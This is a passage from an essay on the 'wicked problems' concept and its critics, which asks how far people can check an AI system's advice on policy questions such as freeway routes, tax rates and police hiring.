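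Arrhenius and Roussos raise a similar objection to Rittel and Webber's claim that no procedure could identify the correct explanation of street crime. They reply that criminologists today would look for the combination of causes that the data support best, rather than for a single cause. Rittel and Webber also thought that people arguing about policy can explain away awkward results more freely than scientists can. But scientists also rescue their theories by adding assumptions after the fact, and criminologists have methods for testing which theory fits the evidence.

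Rittel and Webber could answer that they meant something in between. They wrote that a city cannot *easily* correct a freeway, and moving the road will not bring back the old neighbourhood. On uniqueness, they claimed only that two cities might always differ in a decisive way. These moderate readings are plausible, but they describe properties that come in degrees. A motorway is harder to undo than a bus lane, for example, and a difference of degree does not divide problems into two classes.

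People who use the same list therefore disagree widely about what it covers. In 1967, Churchman had the impression that all problems outside play were wicked. Fifty years later, the political scientist Guy Peters, whom Arrhenius and Roussos quote, wrote that relatively few of the problems facing governments were wicked in the full sense, for which he required all ten properties and two more that he added. Rittel and Webber left it unclear whether a problem needs all ten. Arrhenius and Roussos cite a likely reason from Termeer, which is that the ten points began as arguments against a fully rational approach to planning and later readers took them for the characteristics of a type of problem. This excuses Rittel and Webber more than their followers, because an argument against a method can succeed even if it is imprecise, but a test for sorting problems needs to give the same result whoever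 applies it.

Researchers still use the list as such a test. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should serve the planet as well as people, builds a "diagnostic for wickedness" from the ten properties. Sridhar, Low and Gluckman hardly rely on the list in *Systems thinking, foresight and wicked problems*. They call New Zealand's youth mental distress, intergenerational disadvantage, housing pressures and long-term decline in productivity wicked because they are complex, interconnected and resistant to singular solutions. By that standard, it is hard to name a major policy problem that is not wicked. *The wicked, wicked problems*, the Institute for Futures Studies' English summary of the Swedish article, concludes that the word is only "a dramatic label". Arrhenius and Roussos suspect that the label is useful to researchers because it makes a problem sound more deserving of a grant than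 a tame one.

### Problems as judgements

In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019), Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of a wicked problem on philosophical and practical grounds, so a clearer list of its properties would not satisfy them. They argue that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems before Rittel and Webber wrote.

Their philosophical objection starts from what a problem is. In the later paper, Hoppe and Turnbull define it as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, which makes it a judgement about a situation rather than a thing in the world with properties of its own. Forty burglaries a year in one street is a fact that becomes a problem when people judge that there should be fewer, and they may see it as a problem of policing or of unemployment. Rittel and Webber partly accepted this when they wrote that people's world views determine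 how they explain a problem, but they also wrote as if wicked and tame problems were two kinds of thing that exist independently of the observer. Lönngren and van Poeck (2021), in *Wicked problems: a mapping review of the literature*, note the same mixture in the 1973 article and find the two views combined, apparently unknowingly, in eight later papers.

Turnbull and Hoppe replace the two classes with a scale they call problematicity. The later paper defines it as the degree to which an answer remains weak and open to question. When problematicity is low, people treat the answer as settled and almost forget that there was a question. When it is high, people have reason to reopen the matter. Both uncertainty about the facts and disagreement about norms and interests can raise it, and Hoppe combines the two into a typology of problems. The 2019 article describes problematicity mainly as political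 distance, or how far apart the parties are in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices.

The critics also point to how officials work in practice. Officials split a problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others, until they have partial answers that people can act on. Meanwhile, they negotiate over the political distance. Commuters and residents who will never agree on how many homes a minute saved on the commute is worth may still agree on compensation for a displaced household, or on a tunnel under one district, and that may be enough for the city to start building.

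A settled question can also reopen. Hoppe and Turnbull write that the same cluster of problems may appear unstructured now and structured later, and that surprises or shifts of power can make it unstructured again. They also warn that people in power tend to prefer structured problems, and may present a problem as well structured while other groups still dispute what it is. In such a case, power and publicity have suppressed a question that argument and evidence have not resolved.

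The scale can explain how an issue becomes bitterly disputed after a decade of being routine, which a list of fixed properties cannot. It works less well for problems that are hard because too little is known. According to the abstract of the 2019 article, high problematicity arises only when the parties keep wide political distances between them. But nearly everyone wants to prevent dementia, and that agreement has not produced an answer. The later paper handles this case better because it counts uncertain knowledge separately.

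Turnbull and Hoppe also grant that any situation may turn out "wicked" once people question it thoroughly, unless they have plausible ways to reduce the uncertainty and legitimate ways to reduce the distance. The sociologist John Law similarly argues in *Working Well with Wickedness* (2015) that all problems are wicked and that people can handle them only by making them benign for a time. So Turnbull and Hoppe reject the class of wicked problems but keep much of what Rittel and Webber said about the problems in it.

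The critics also disagree with one another. Arrhenius and Roussos expect social scientists to find the best-supported explanation of street crime, and they dislike the concept because they think it makes people too pessimistic about such work. Bacchi (2018), in *troubling wicked problems*, objects for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the term reinforces a problem-solving mindset, because people who call obesity a wicked problem take the issue as given and do not ask how governing practices produced it. A reader can accept that the term causes confusion without accepting both accounts of what is wrong with it.

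### The case for keeping the term

Brian Head, a professor of public policy who has also held senior posts in government, accepts much of the criticism. In *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019), he complains that researchers have relied too heavily on the division between wicked and tame problems and have often ignored what other policy scholars learned in the meantime. He would place problems on a continuum or in a more detailed typology. He also faults Rittel and Webber for not developing a clear account of how to plan better.

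Head nevertheless keeps the term, mainly because of values. He argues that science and "more data" cannot settle differences of values, so the people concerned have to manage them through argument and negotiation. Arrhenius and Roussos do not dispute that such differences exist, and Head still recommends using the best available evidence, pilot programmes and quick evaluations. On this point the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether the word "wicked" helps people remember that evidence is not enough.

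Head thinks the concept is still useful, because politicians and officials keep forgetting that some problems can't be solved. For example, a politician may promise to "solve" illegal immigration by tightening the border, or a government may split a large problem into small projects with separate managers, with nobody watching how the projects affect one another. Head wants governments to show that they are managing such problems well and to stop claiming that they can fix them. His warning about small projects also applies to the partial answers that Turnbull and Hoppe recommend. A city planning a freeway could settle compensation, noise barriers and a tunnel one at a time and still end up with a road that few people wanted.

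His reply to the charge of vagueness is weaker. If wickedness lies on a continuum, calling a problem wicked conveys little until someone specifies in what respect and how much. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that many of the revised definitions have several hundred citations each, so the attempts to fix the term have given it more meanings. The term's defenders also disagree about how to fix it. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts of Variety and Constraint* abandons the distinction between scientific and social contexts, as the critics demand, but insists, against Head, that wicked and tame are types of difficulty, not degrees of it.

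Lönngren and van Poeck measured how far the term "wicked problems" has spread and how loosely researchers use it. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned fewer than ten papers a year on wicked problems from 1973 to 2001 and more than 200 for 2017. Academic publishing as a whole also grew in those years, but not by nearly as much. They then analysed 55 papers and listed the other terms that appeared alongside "wicked problems", often as synonyms. They found 116, including "intractable problems" and "messes", and 86 of these occurred in only one paper.

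In 54 of the 55 papers, researchers used the concept to attack an established approach, promote another, or do both. Some information systems researchers, for example, called climate change wicked and argued that their own discipline could help with it. The sample favoured much-cited papers and papers that discuss the concept explicitly, so careful use is probably rarer in the literature as a whole. This is good evidence for the charge of vagueness, and Lönngren and van Poeck reasonably conclude that anyone using the term to describe or analyse problems must define it first.

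They do not conclude that researchers should abandon the concept. A loose concept can still prompt people to ask better questions early in a project, or to doubt a method they have taken for granted. Lönngren saw this in her own work on engineering education, where teachers often welcomed the idea because their students learn to apply set algorithms to well-defined "story problems". Researchers in environmental education were less impressed, and one anonymous conference reviewer dismissed the term as unscientific "jargon".

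Her experience is some evidence against Arrhenius and Roussos's claim that nobody now believes political problems can be handled on the simple engineering model. Some engineers still train on that model, although training on set problems doesn't mean they believe politics consists of them.

### What the criticism implies for AI advice

None of these critics discusses AI advice, but one can infer from their arguments that if the distinction between science and policy does not hold, people cannot tell from a question's subject whether they can check an AI system's answer.

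Whether a question is about policy or science therefore does not by itself show whether people can check an AI system's answer. Suppose a council asks an AI system whether a new motorway would shorten journeys. Qualified people can check the answer's figures, its calculations and its account of what happened after other cities built similar roads. If Arrhenius and Roussos are right that motorways are sufficiently alike, what happened in those cities is evidence about the new one. When the system gives a figure for climate sensitivity, specialists can examine the data and reasoning behind it, but they cannot test the figure directly and may disagree about which models deserve the most weight. Someone who trusts the climate answer more because it is scientific may therefore be trusting the answer that is harder to check.

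It is more useful to ask whether the people entitled to judge an answer already share a standard. Simon's account suggests that they will in fields where professionals have turned a problem into an exercise, such as sizing the drains under a road. Hoppe and Turnbull's warning applies outside those fields. If the council asks for "the most cost-effective route", the system can return a tidy ranking that puts some price on a lost home, even if that price is zero. Unless someone asks what the price was, the council may treat the dispute as closed although nobody agreed to it. Better social science would not help here, because the criticism of Rittel and Webber does not affect the case of the two routes and the perfect forecast.

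A council could try to avoid a wicked problem by asking a more precise question. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) claims that suitably realistic and precise versions of the problems it lists are not wicked, though it grants that those which directly invoke human values are better candidates. Precision makes answers easier to check, but sometimes by changing the question. "How can the city reduce street crime?" might become "How can the city cut recorded robberies by a tenth within two years?" Anyone could check the result against the police figures, but the police could reach the target by recording fewer robberies, which would not help a resident who is afraid to walk home after dark.

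## Which public questions fit the description

Rittel and Webber thought that nearly all public policy issues were wicked, including where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate, how to change a school curriculum and how to deal with crime. Their critics reply that the ten properties fit either everything or almost nothing. A middle view is that wickedness comes in degrees and in more than one kind. The scale of problematicity in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* is one version of this view. The middle view is the most helpful to someone who has received an answer from an AI system, because she can ask which part of the question is hard to check, and how hard.

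### How many problems have every property

Researchers have called many kinds of problems wicked. Danken, Dribbisch and Lange (2016), in *Studying Wicked Problems Forty Years On*, reviewed 105 journal articles from 1991 to August 2014 and found about a hundred problems described as wicked, from wildfires and gun control to food security and the management of diversity. Environmental problems came up in 41 per cent of the articles, and climate change alone in about a fifth. The same articles named only 12 tame problems. People who write about wicked problems look for them, so these counts don't show how common each kind is among the problems governments face.

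The short list of tame problems includes timetabling the railways, training the army, negotiating wages, building nuclear power plants and enacting a policy to eliminate terrorism, although terrorism is a standard example of a wicked problem. Danken and colleagues suggest that some of these problems are technical, while for others people already have an institution for bargaining or have finished bargaining. A tame problem may therefore be what remains after people have settled on a response to a wicked one. For example, engineers can build a nuclear plant to a specification once a government has decided to have one and chosen the site, but few people would call the government's decision tame.

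For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the concept does not seem useful for sorting problems into strict categories, but they think that knowing which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it and design a response.

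Requiring a problem to have all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties is a demanding test. If each property applied to 80 per cent of policy problems, independently of the others, only about 11 per cent of problems would have all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The properties probably tend to occur together, which would raise the figure, but a problem with eight or nine of them would still fail the test.

The survey is therefore strong evidence against Rittel and Webber only if a problem must have every property to be "wicked", and they left that unclear. It also measures experts' perceptions, and Rittel and Webber might object to using experts as judges. According to Pesch and Vermaas, they held that expert planners treat any policy problem as tame. That objection is weaker because it would protect the claim from any survey of experts, whatever the result.

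For AI advice, which of the ten properties a problem has matters more than how many it has. A city may have excellent data on a problem and a remedy it can easily undo, but residents who disagree about what would count as success. Such a problem lacks most of the ten properties, yet nobody can fully check a recommendation on it.

### Degrees of wickedness

Head, who defends the term, worked with John Alford, another scholar of public administration, on a version that allows for degrees of wickedness. According to *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), they think that people who see a problem as one intractable mass don't know where to start. Such people also tend to count anything short of complete success as defeat, and to demand a transformation, which leaves little time to "slow-cook" small interventions.

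Alford and Head replace the two classes with a grid of nine cells. The rows describe the problem:

- Decision makers understand both the problem and its solution.
- They understand the problem and its causes but don't know the solution.
- They know neither.

The columns describe the people who can help or hinder a response. In the easiest column, officials and outside parties share the relevant knowledge and have compatible interests. In the middle column, the parties hold different pieces of the knowledge but broadly agree on what they want. In the hardest column, they hold different pieces of the knowledge and their interests conflict. A tame problem is in the easiest row and column, a fully wicked one is in the hardest row and column, and the rest range from moderately tame to moderately wicked.

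Suppose a city wants to know why ambulances arrive late in one district. The dispatchers know when calls come in, the crews know which streets are blocked, and the hospital knows how long crews wait to hand over patients. All of them want faster ambulances. An AI system could be very useful because it could combine the three sets of records and let each party check the part it knows. If the reason is that the city moved an ambulance station to serve a richer district, the system could establish that too, but the two districts would still disagree about where the station belongs.

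As ANZSOG describes the grid, it has no column for people who share all the knowledge but want different things, such as the commuters and residents who accept a perfect forecast of two freeway routes. The omission matters because more information can help people whose knowledge is scattered but may not help people whose interests conflict. Alford and Head do separate the two in their list of six conditions that make a problem more likely to be wicked. Three concern knowledge: the facts may be unknowable, different parties may hold different parts of them, or the way people frame an issue may give some facts too much attention and others too little. The other three are conflicting interests or values, a distribution of power that lets strong parties overwhelm weak ones, and a technical side of the problem that is intractable in itself.

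Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, also propose a lower standard of success. They consider "solving" a wicked problem impossible and perhaps unnecessary, and would judge governments on whether they make progress or manage the problem better. This makes advice somewhat easier to check. Nobody can show that a plan has solved homelessness, but a city can compare the number of people sleeping outdoors this winter with last winter's. People would still have to agree that a lower number is progress even if, say, more people are in crowded shelters.

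### Complexity and disagreement

In June 2026, Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco published a newer framework in *Policy and Society*. They explain in *Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), on the website of the Dutch research organisation TNO, that they reviewed 25 influential typologies from policy studies, systems science and management science. They repeatedly found a distinction between difficulty that lies in the system a policy is meant to change and difficulty that lies in the differences between the people involved.

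System complexity is how hard a policy's effects are to predict because many parts interact and feed back on each other. In the COVID-19 pandemic, infections affected hospitals, hospitals affected the rules, and the rules affected the economy and people's behaviour, which in turn affected infections. Stakeholder divergence is how much the people affected differ in values, interests, knowledge and power. Governments, businesses, health experts and citizens disagreed about how much freedom and income to give up for protection. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) gives a pandemic example for each of the four resulting types.

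| Type of problem | System complexity | Stakeholder divergence | Example from the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tame complexity | Low | Low | Organising local food deliveries to vulnerable people in a lockdown |
| Complex analytical problem | High | Low | Allocating hospital resources to COVID-19 patients |
| Social dilemma | Low | High | Introducing remote-work policies |
| Complex societal problem | High | High | Designing a strategy for the pandemic's effects on mental health |

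Remote work shows why the framework needs both dimensions. A firm's managers can predict fairly easily what will happen if staff stay at home three days a week. The difficulty is that some employees want quiet, others want company, and those who work at a machine or a till cannot work from home at all. A better model of the office would not help much with that. A mental-health strategy is difficult in both ways. Its effects are hard to predict because loneliness, unemployment, closed schools and fear of infection all affect one another, and people disagree about whose distress should come first.

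The pandemic as a whole scores high on both dimensions, yet questions within it fall under all four types. Each question therefore needs to be judged separately, rather than by whether "the pandemic" or "climate change" as a whole is wicked. This also applies to problems that seem scientific. Newman and Head's *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* examines climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, and concludes that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, even where scientific knowledge is central. For example, toxicologists can test whether a modified maize is safe to eat, but those tests can't settle whether one company should own the seed.

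Lazo, Kerstens and Greco recommend a different response to each kind of difficulty. They suggest modelling and scenario analysis for an energy problem that is hard mainly because of congested power lines and delayed effects, and dialogue and participation for a land-use dispute that is hard mainly because values and responsibilities conflict. By the same reasoning, an AI system that is good at modelling should help more with the energy problem than with the land-use dispute. Engineers can also check its congestion forecast against the flows they later measure.

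Stakeholder divergence combines disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Two towns might score equally high on it, one because residents dispute how much traffic a road will carry and the other because they dispute how many homes are worth losing to build one. Evidence could settle much of the first dispute. At the framework's more detailed levels, analysts score knowledge and values separately and draw the result as a "fingerprint" of the problem. A figure in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (Head, 2022) also treats uncertainty, divergence of values and complexity as separate dimensions. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI answer can be checked needs the framework's more detailed levels, because the four types alone can hide whether a dispute is about facts or values.

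Different parties may also see the same issue differently, so TNO recommends comparing the fingerprints they draw. If commuters rate the value conflict over a freeway as low and residents rate it as high, their disagreement is a sign that they have no agreed standard.

### Eight questions sorted

The table below assesses Rittel and Webber's four questions and four others against the requirements for checking an answer. "In time" means soon enough to correct the decision or to inform the next one. The entries are judgements, not based on a survey, and slightly rewording a question could change several of them.

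| Question | Is there an agreed standard? | Can people observe the outcome in time? | Can they repeat the attempt? | Which part of an AI answer could they check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should a city deliver food to people on its list in a lockdown? | Mostly: the right food arrives on time | Yes, within days | Yes, every week | Nearly all: routes, costs and deliveries |
| How should a railway timetable its trains? | Partly: trains must not conflict, but towns compete for services | Yes, within weeks | Mostly, at the next timetable change | Whether the timetable works, and the journey times it gives |
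| How should hospitals share out scarce beds? | Partly: save lives, but whose comes first? | Mostly, within weeks | With new patients, but not for those turned away | Forecasts of demand, staffing and survival |
| What should the rate of income tax be? | No | Revenue yes; wider effects slowly and uncertainly | Partly: a legislature can change the rate back | Legality, sums, who pays and the revenue forecast |
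| What should schools teach? | Partly: children should learn to read, but people dispute much of the rest | Test results yes; effects on adult life no | With new pupils, but not for those already taught | Test results and the account of other schools' experience |
| How should a city reduce street crime? | Partly: fewer victims, but people dispute the acceptable cost in money and liberty | Recorded crime yes; its causes less clearly | Patrols yes; a prison sentence no | Crime figures, costs, legality and results elsewhere |
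| Where should a freeway go? | No | Traffic within years; the rejected route never | No | Building costs, homes lost, legality and the traffic model |
| How fast should a country cut its emissions? | No | Emissions yes; most of the climate benefit no | Partly: it can revise the target but cannot rerun the decades | Emissions arithmetic, physical science and near-term costs |

The food deliveries are an easy case because people agree on both the evidence and the aim. Head writes in a post for LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2022) that governments can settle some administrative and technical issues quickly under those conditions. The wording also makes the case easier, because it refers to people "on its list" and leaves out any argument the residents may have had about who belonged on it.

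The entry on hospital beds differs from ANZSOG's summary of the 2026 framework, which presents hospital allocation as a problem with little contestation. There is a good case for that classification, because nearly everyone wants hospitals to save patients. For most of a pandemic, the hard work is predicting admissions and moving staff and equipment to the right places, which is all hospitals have to do when there are enough beds.

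But suppose two patients need the last bed. It would raise an 80-year-old's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and a 30-year-old's by 40. If they survive, the older patient can expect to live another 8 years and the younger another 50. Giving the bed to the older patient saves more lives on average, 0.5 against 0.4. Giving it to the younger patient saves more years of life, 20 against 4. A hospital could also reject both calculations and treat whoever arrived first. An AI system cannot optimise the allocation until someone chooses among these rules. The classification is therefore right only while there are enough beds, which may change within a week.

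The entry on income tax is "Partly", although Rittel and Webber regarded every attempt at a wicked problem as a one-shot operation. The weaker rating seems fair, because a tax rate is much easier to undo than a road. A legislature can raise a rate in one year and lower it in another, and neighbouring countries or states that leave their own rates alone provide some comparison. But no two years have the same economy, a firm that moves away may not return, and people who expect a quick reversal will behave differently from people who don't.

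Changing a tax rate repeatedly would mainly improve forecasts of revenue and of how people respond. It would not show how much more the rich should pay than the poor. Setting a tax rate is therefore a wicked problem mainly because there is no agreed standard for judging the answer. Choosing where to build a freeway has the same difficulty, but the choice also cannot be repeated or completely tested. Rittel and Webber put the two questions in the same class, but AI advice on the tax rate should be easier to check than advice on the freeway.

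Crime is harder to classify. One could reasonably enter "no" for its standard, since a resident who fears robbery and a resident who fears the police may want opposite things from a patrol. The entry is "partly" because hardly anyone wants more robberies, so a plan that costs more, restricts people more and prevents no crime would fail by every side's standard. How well researchers can isolate the effect of policing is a separate question about evidence.

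Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, put climate change in a separate class of "super wicked" problems because time is running out, those who cause the problem also seek to provide a solution, the central authority that could deal with it is weak or absent, and people give too little weight to the future. These features help explain why governments find it so hard to act, but most of them have little to do with whether an answer can be checked. A weak central authority makes a plan harder to carry out, but it does not stop anyone from checking the plan's arithmetic. The shortage of time does make checking harder, because it leaves less room to try a policy, watch the result and try again.

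Qualified people could check something in every row, including the last two, but in most rows they could not check the recommendation itself.

### Precision and premature taming

If the wording of a question affects how wicked it is, people might avoid the difficulty by wording their questions better. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* reviews the agenda of AI2050, a research programme that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund. The agenda's problems include matching AI systems' goals to human goals, dealing with economic disruption and governing the technology. The paper holds that precise and realistic versions of these problems are not wicked, and it expresses hope for "partial solutions to suitably sharpened versions of the problems". This is a modest claim, since such solutions may leave much of the original problems untouched.

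The same paper describes a successful case of sharpening from AI research. Researchers often turn a broad aim into a contest on a fixed task, with test data that competitors should not have seen. For example, the vague aim of making computers recognise what they see became the task of labelling a set of photographs correctly, which can be scored. Success on one such test, ImageNet, did much to popularise the neural networks behind current AI. The paper also reports that commercial systems for recognising objects seem to work better in wealthy households than in poor ones, so a good score on a set of photographs had not guaranteed that the systems would work in every home. Precision also helped to reveal this fault, because researchers could test the narrower question of whether the systems worked equally well in poor households.

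Rittel and Webber considered it morally objectionable for a planner to tame a wicked problem prematurely, meaning to treat it as a clear technical task while people still dispute what the task is. Their reason comes from the first property. In the passage that the Nautilus Institute quotes, they argue that a planner would need an inventory of all conceivable solutions to describe the problem in enough detail. In practice, she has only a few solutions in mind, so her precise question will suit those.

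A simple tax model shows how much a precise question can leave out. Suppose that taxable income is 100 units when the rate is zero and falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 40 per cent, taxable income is 60 and the government collects 24. At 50 per cent, taxable income is 50 and it collects 25. At 60 per cent, it collects 24 again. The question "Which rate raises the most revenue?" has an exact answer, 50 per cent, and anyone can check it. But raising the rate from 40 to 50 per cent adds one unit of revenue and reduces taxable income by ten. Plenty of people who want well-funded public services would still reject that trade-off, and the answer doesn't take their objection into account. The model is unrealistically simple, but a realistic one would have the same limitation.

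It is right to make a question more precise when the people entitled to judge the answer accept the narrower question before they see the answer, and know what it leaves out. Parents and teachers who disagree about religion, history and sex education may all agree to ask which of two programmes leaves more seven-year-olds able to read a set passage. A school board that uses an AI system to answer this question tames part of the curriculum problem and leaves the rest open. If the board asked instead which curriculum would produce the highest earnings at thirty, the answer would be harder to check. The board would also have decided, without any argument, that earnings are what schools are for, so Rittel and Webber's objection would apply to it.

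The word "premature" implies that taming can also come at the right time. Danken and colleagues' suggestion about settled problems helps identify that time. Suppose a city has held its hearings, voted for route B and fixed the compensation for each household. "What is the cheapest way to build route B within the agreed noise limits?" is now a fair question, and engineers can check most of an AI system's answer to it. Asking it a month before the vote would have assumed the outcome. *Coping, taming or solving* (2017) likewise treats taming as a strategy for governing wicked problems, distinct from solving them and from merely coping with them.

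Researchers also called wage negotiations tame, although employers and unions do not agree on what a fair wage is. They do agree on who bargains, by what rules, and that signing a deal ends the negotiation, which gives them a stopping rule. This procedure would not help them check whether an AI system's proposal of 4 per cent was fair, but they could check its figures on inflation and profits, and could still sign a deal.

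People can also change the proposal instead of the question. A city can close a street to cars for three months, observe the result and reopen the street, but it can't try out a freeway this way. Alford and Head think talk of wicked problems discourages small steps like this. A trial lets people check more of an answer without narrowing the aim, though shopkeepers and cyclists may still disagree about whether it went well.

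Users can easily miss it when an AI system narrows their question. An official who asks how to improve the city's schools may receive a list of measures ranked by their estimated effect on test scores. She can check every number and find no errors, even though the system never asked whether she meant higher test scores.

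## How far the effects of a policy can be tested

A list of school measures ranked by their estimated effects is useful only if someone can estimate those effects. Rittel and Webber thought this was mostly impossible. They called every attempt at a wicked problem a "one-shot operation" because "there is no opportunity to learn by trial-and-error". If they were right, nobody could check even the factual part of an AI system's policy advice, such as a forecast of the freeway's traffic.

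### Three meanings of "one-shot"

The phrase covers three separate claims about an action: that nobody can undo it, that nobody can repeat it under the same conditions, and that nobody can learn from it. Rittel and Webber argue mainly for the first. They note that large public works are effectively irreversible, that the money is gone, and that trying to reverse a bad decision creates a new set of wicked problems. A chess player, by contrast, can try various runs "without penalty". Irreversibility makes a policy trial expensive, and most of the burden falls on people other than the planner, but the trial may still teach something.

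The effects of an action can sometimes be tested even if it cannot be undone. A surgeon cannot put back an appendix, but surgeons have learned a lot about removing them by comparing a great many patients. A city can introduce its first congestion charge only once, because drivers will remember it if the city abolishes the charge and tries again. Traffic counts from before and after, and from similar cities without a charge, are still evidence of its effects. A reversible policy can also be hard to test. A city that closes a street to cars in the same month that a tram line opens there can reopen the street at any time, but if trade in the shops improves, nobody will know whether the closure or the tram caused it.

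People can learn from comparison as well as from trial and error. Trial and error requires the same person to try again after a failure, which a mayor who has just built a freeway can't do. A comparison can use attempts that many people have made once each. A mayor who hires a hundred police officers will see only one version of what happens next, but hundreds of other mayors have also hired officers, in different numbers and different years.

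### Police numbers and street crime

Rittel and Webber use police hiring to illustrate why nobody can test an explanation of a wicked problem. They imagine a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and enlarges its force. In the following years arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the national economy. A defender of the plan can say that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals made this city an exception, or that the effects need more time. He can even claim success because arrests went up. Rittel and Webber conclude that nobody can put the hypothesis to a crucial test, since each city is unique and rigorous experiments are impossible.

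Figures from one city would not settle the argument, and a crude comparison between cities could confuse it further. Cities tend to hire police when crime is rising, so the places with the most new officers may also have the most new crime. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, using records from 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. They compared each city with itself in other years and with other cities in the same state in the same year, and adjusted for population, income, poverty, unemployment, the city's budget and the make-up of its residents.

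These adjustments don't rule out that crime caused the hiring, so Chalfin and colleagues turned to federal grants that, starting in 1994, paid cities to hire officers. They argue that after accounting for which departments applied and what other grants they received, the timing of a hiring grant should have little to do with a city's own crime trend. They used only the part of the change in police numbers that the grants explain. Suppose, to simplify, that grants add 50 officers to a group of cities and that homicides there fall by five compared with similar cities. The estimated effect is then 0.1 fewer homicides per added officer. Economists call such a study quasi-experimental because the timing of the grants partly substitutes for random assignment.

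Their other method deals with mistakes in official counts of police officers. When these mistakes are random, they make the effect of police look smaller than it is. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Census Bureau count officers separately, so the researchers could use one count to correct for errors in the other. This method gives more precise estimates than the grants do, but it doesn't show whether crime caused the hiring. To rule that out, Chalfin and colleagues argue that cities cannot hire quickly enough to respond to crime within a year.

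The table gives their estimates of the yearly effect of one more officer. Each range runs between the results of the two methods, so it isn't a margin of error.

| Outcome | Effect of one more officer | Difference by race, relative to population |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides | 0.06 to 0.1 fewer | Fall about twice as large for Black victims |
| Serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary | About 18 to 24 fewer | No data by race |
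| Arrests for serious crimes | 0.97 to 1.6 fewer | Fall 4 to 6 times as large for Black people |
| Arrests for low-level offences | 7 to 22 more | For liquor violations and drug possession, rise 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people |

Cities therefore prevented about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they hired. The two homicide estimates are closer when Chalfin and colleagues restrict the counting method to the years that the grants cover, which gives 0.09. The racial differences in homicides and in serious arrests are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 with both methods). The difference for low-level arrests as a whole is much less certain. The grants method gives a rise 70 per cent larger for Black residents, with a *p*-value of 0.1, and the counting method shows no significant difference. Most Hispanic people are classed as white in the arrest data, which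 may hide part of the racial gap.

### Which excuses survive

The plan's defender replied that crime would otherwise have been worse. That claim can now be tested against a comparison, and it was probably right. Crime can rise in a city that is adding police officers and still be lower than it would have been without them.

An influx of criminals might explain what happened in one city. Criminals' movements could explain an average over 242 cities only if criminals had stayed away from cities just when the federal grants arrived. There is also much less reason to ask for more time, because Chalfin and colleagues relate each year's crime to the number of officers in the year before. Their estimates are less useful for judging slow effects, such as the effect of an arrest record on a young man's chances of a job ten years later.

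The claim that rising arrests prove success has the least support. Larger police forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, apparently because there were fewer such crimes. The arrests that increased were for offenses like drinking in public and possessing drugs, so a city that judged its plan by total arrests would have counted a harm as a benefit.

A determined sceptic can still say that the grants went to cities where crime was about to fall anyway, but she then has to explain why, and other researchers can look for signs of it. Rittel and Webber may be right that no single test is decisive, but the hypothesis they gave as an example of an untestable one has since been tested and has held up fairly well.

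Rittel and Webber were closer to the truth about uniqueness. The estimates are averages, and the effect varies between cities. In a 2020 working-paper version, Chalfin and colleagues reported that cities with large Black populations "do not share equally" in the benefits of a larger force. According to the University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed*, hiring in these cities brought disproportionately more low-level arrests without an equal gain in safety. A mayor who relied on the average result could therefore be badly misled by a feature of her own city, as they warned. However, researchers learned by comparing cities that this feature matters, and a mayor can now look up whether her city has it.

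The remaining question is how many low-level arrests a prevented homicide is worth, which is a matter of values. Dividing the arrests by the homicides for each method gives roughly 120 to 220 additional low-level arrests per homicide prevented. Some residents will think a life is obviously worth 200 arrests for drinking or drugs. Others will point out that someone can lose a job over an arrest, and that the police could prevent the homicide without making the arrests. Black residents gain more from the fall in homicides and also bear more of the arrests for drugs and liquor, so this isn't simply a trade of one group's interests against another's. No study of police numbers contains the answer, which plays the same part here as the rate *r* did for the two freeway routes.

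The evidence also does not show that police are the best use of the money. Because Chalfin and colleagues hold each city's total spending fixed, they measure the effect of an officer against whatever the city would otherwise have bought. They mention promising evidence for street lighting, restoring vacant lots and summer jobs for teenagers, but leave open whether cities should move money from the police to such measures. An AI system can say that a hundred more officers would probably reduce homicides by about six to ten a year in an average city, and criminologists can check that answer. To advise the mayor on whether to hire them, the system would also have to judge how much weight to give the arrests they would make and how the alternatives compare.

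### Field experiments, and what happens when a policy grows

Chalfin and colleagues had to find a comparison in past events, whereas researchers who run a field experiment create one. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo are among the best-known users of this method. They shared the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for experiments on how to reduce poverty, as the Institute for Futures Studies notes.

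Suppose a government wants to know whether free school meals improve attendance. Researchers pick fifty of a hundred villages at random, supply meals there and compare attendance in the two groups a year later. The villages differ in wealth, rainfall and many ways nobody has recorded. Since only chance decides which villages get the meals, these differences tend to balance out between the groups, and researchers can calculate how large an imbalance chance might leave. This partly answers Rittel and Webber's worry that some unlisted property of a case might override everything else. Random assignment accounts for unlisted properties *within* the trial, but it doesn't show that the next country resembles the hundred villages.

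Researchers now often publish a trial plan before they have the results, stating what they will measure and how. This prevents them from later choosing a different measure of success, such as arrests. In effect, they set an agreed standard for one narrow question.

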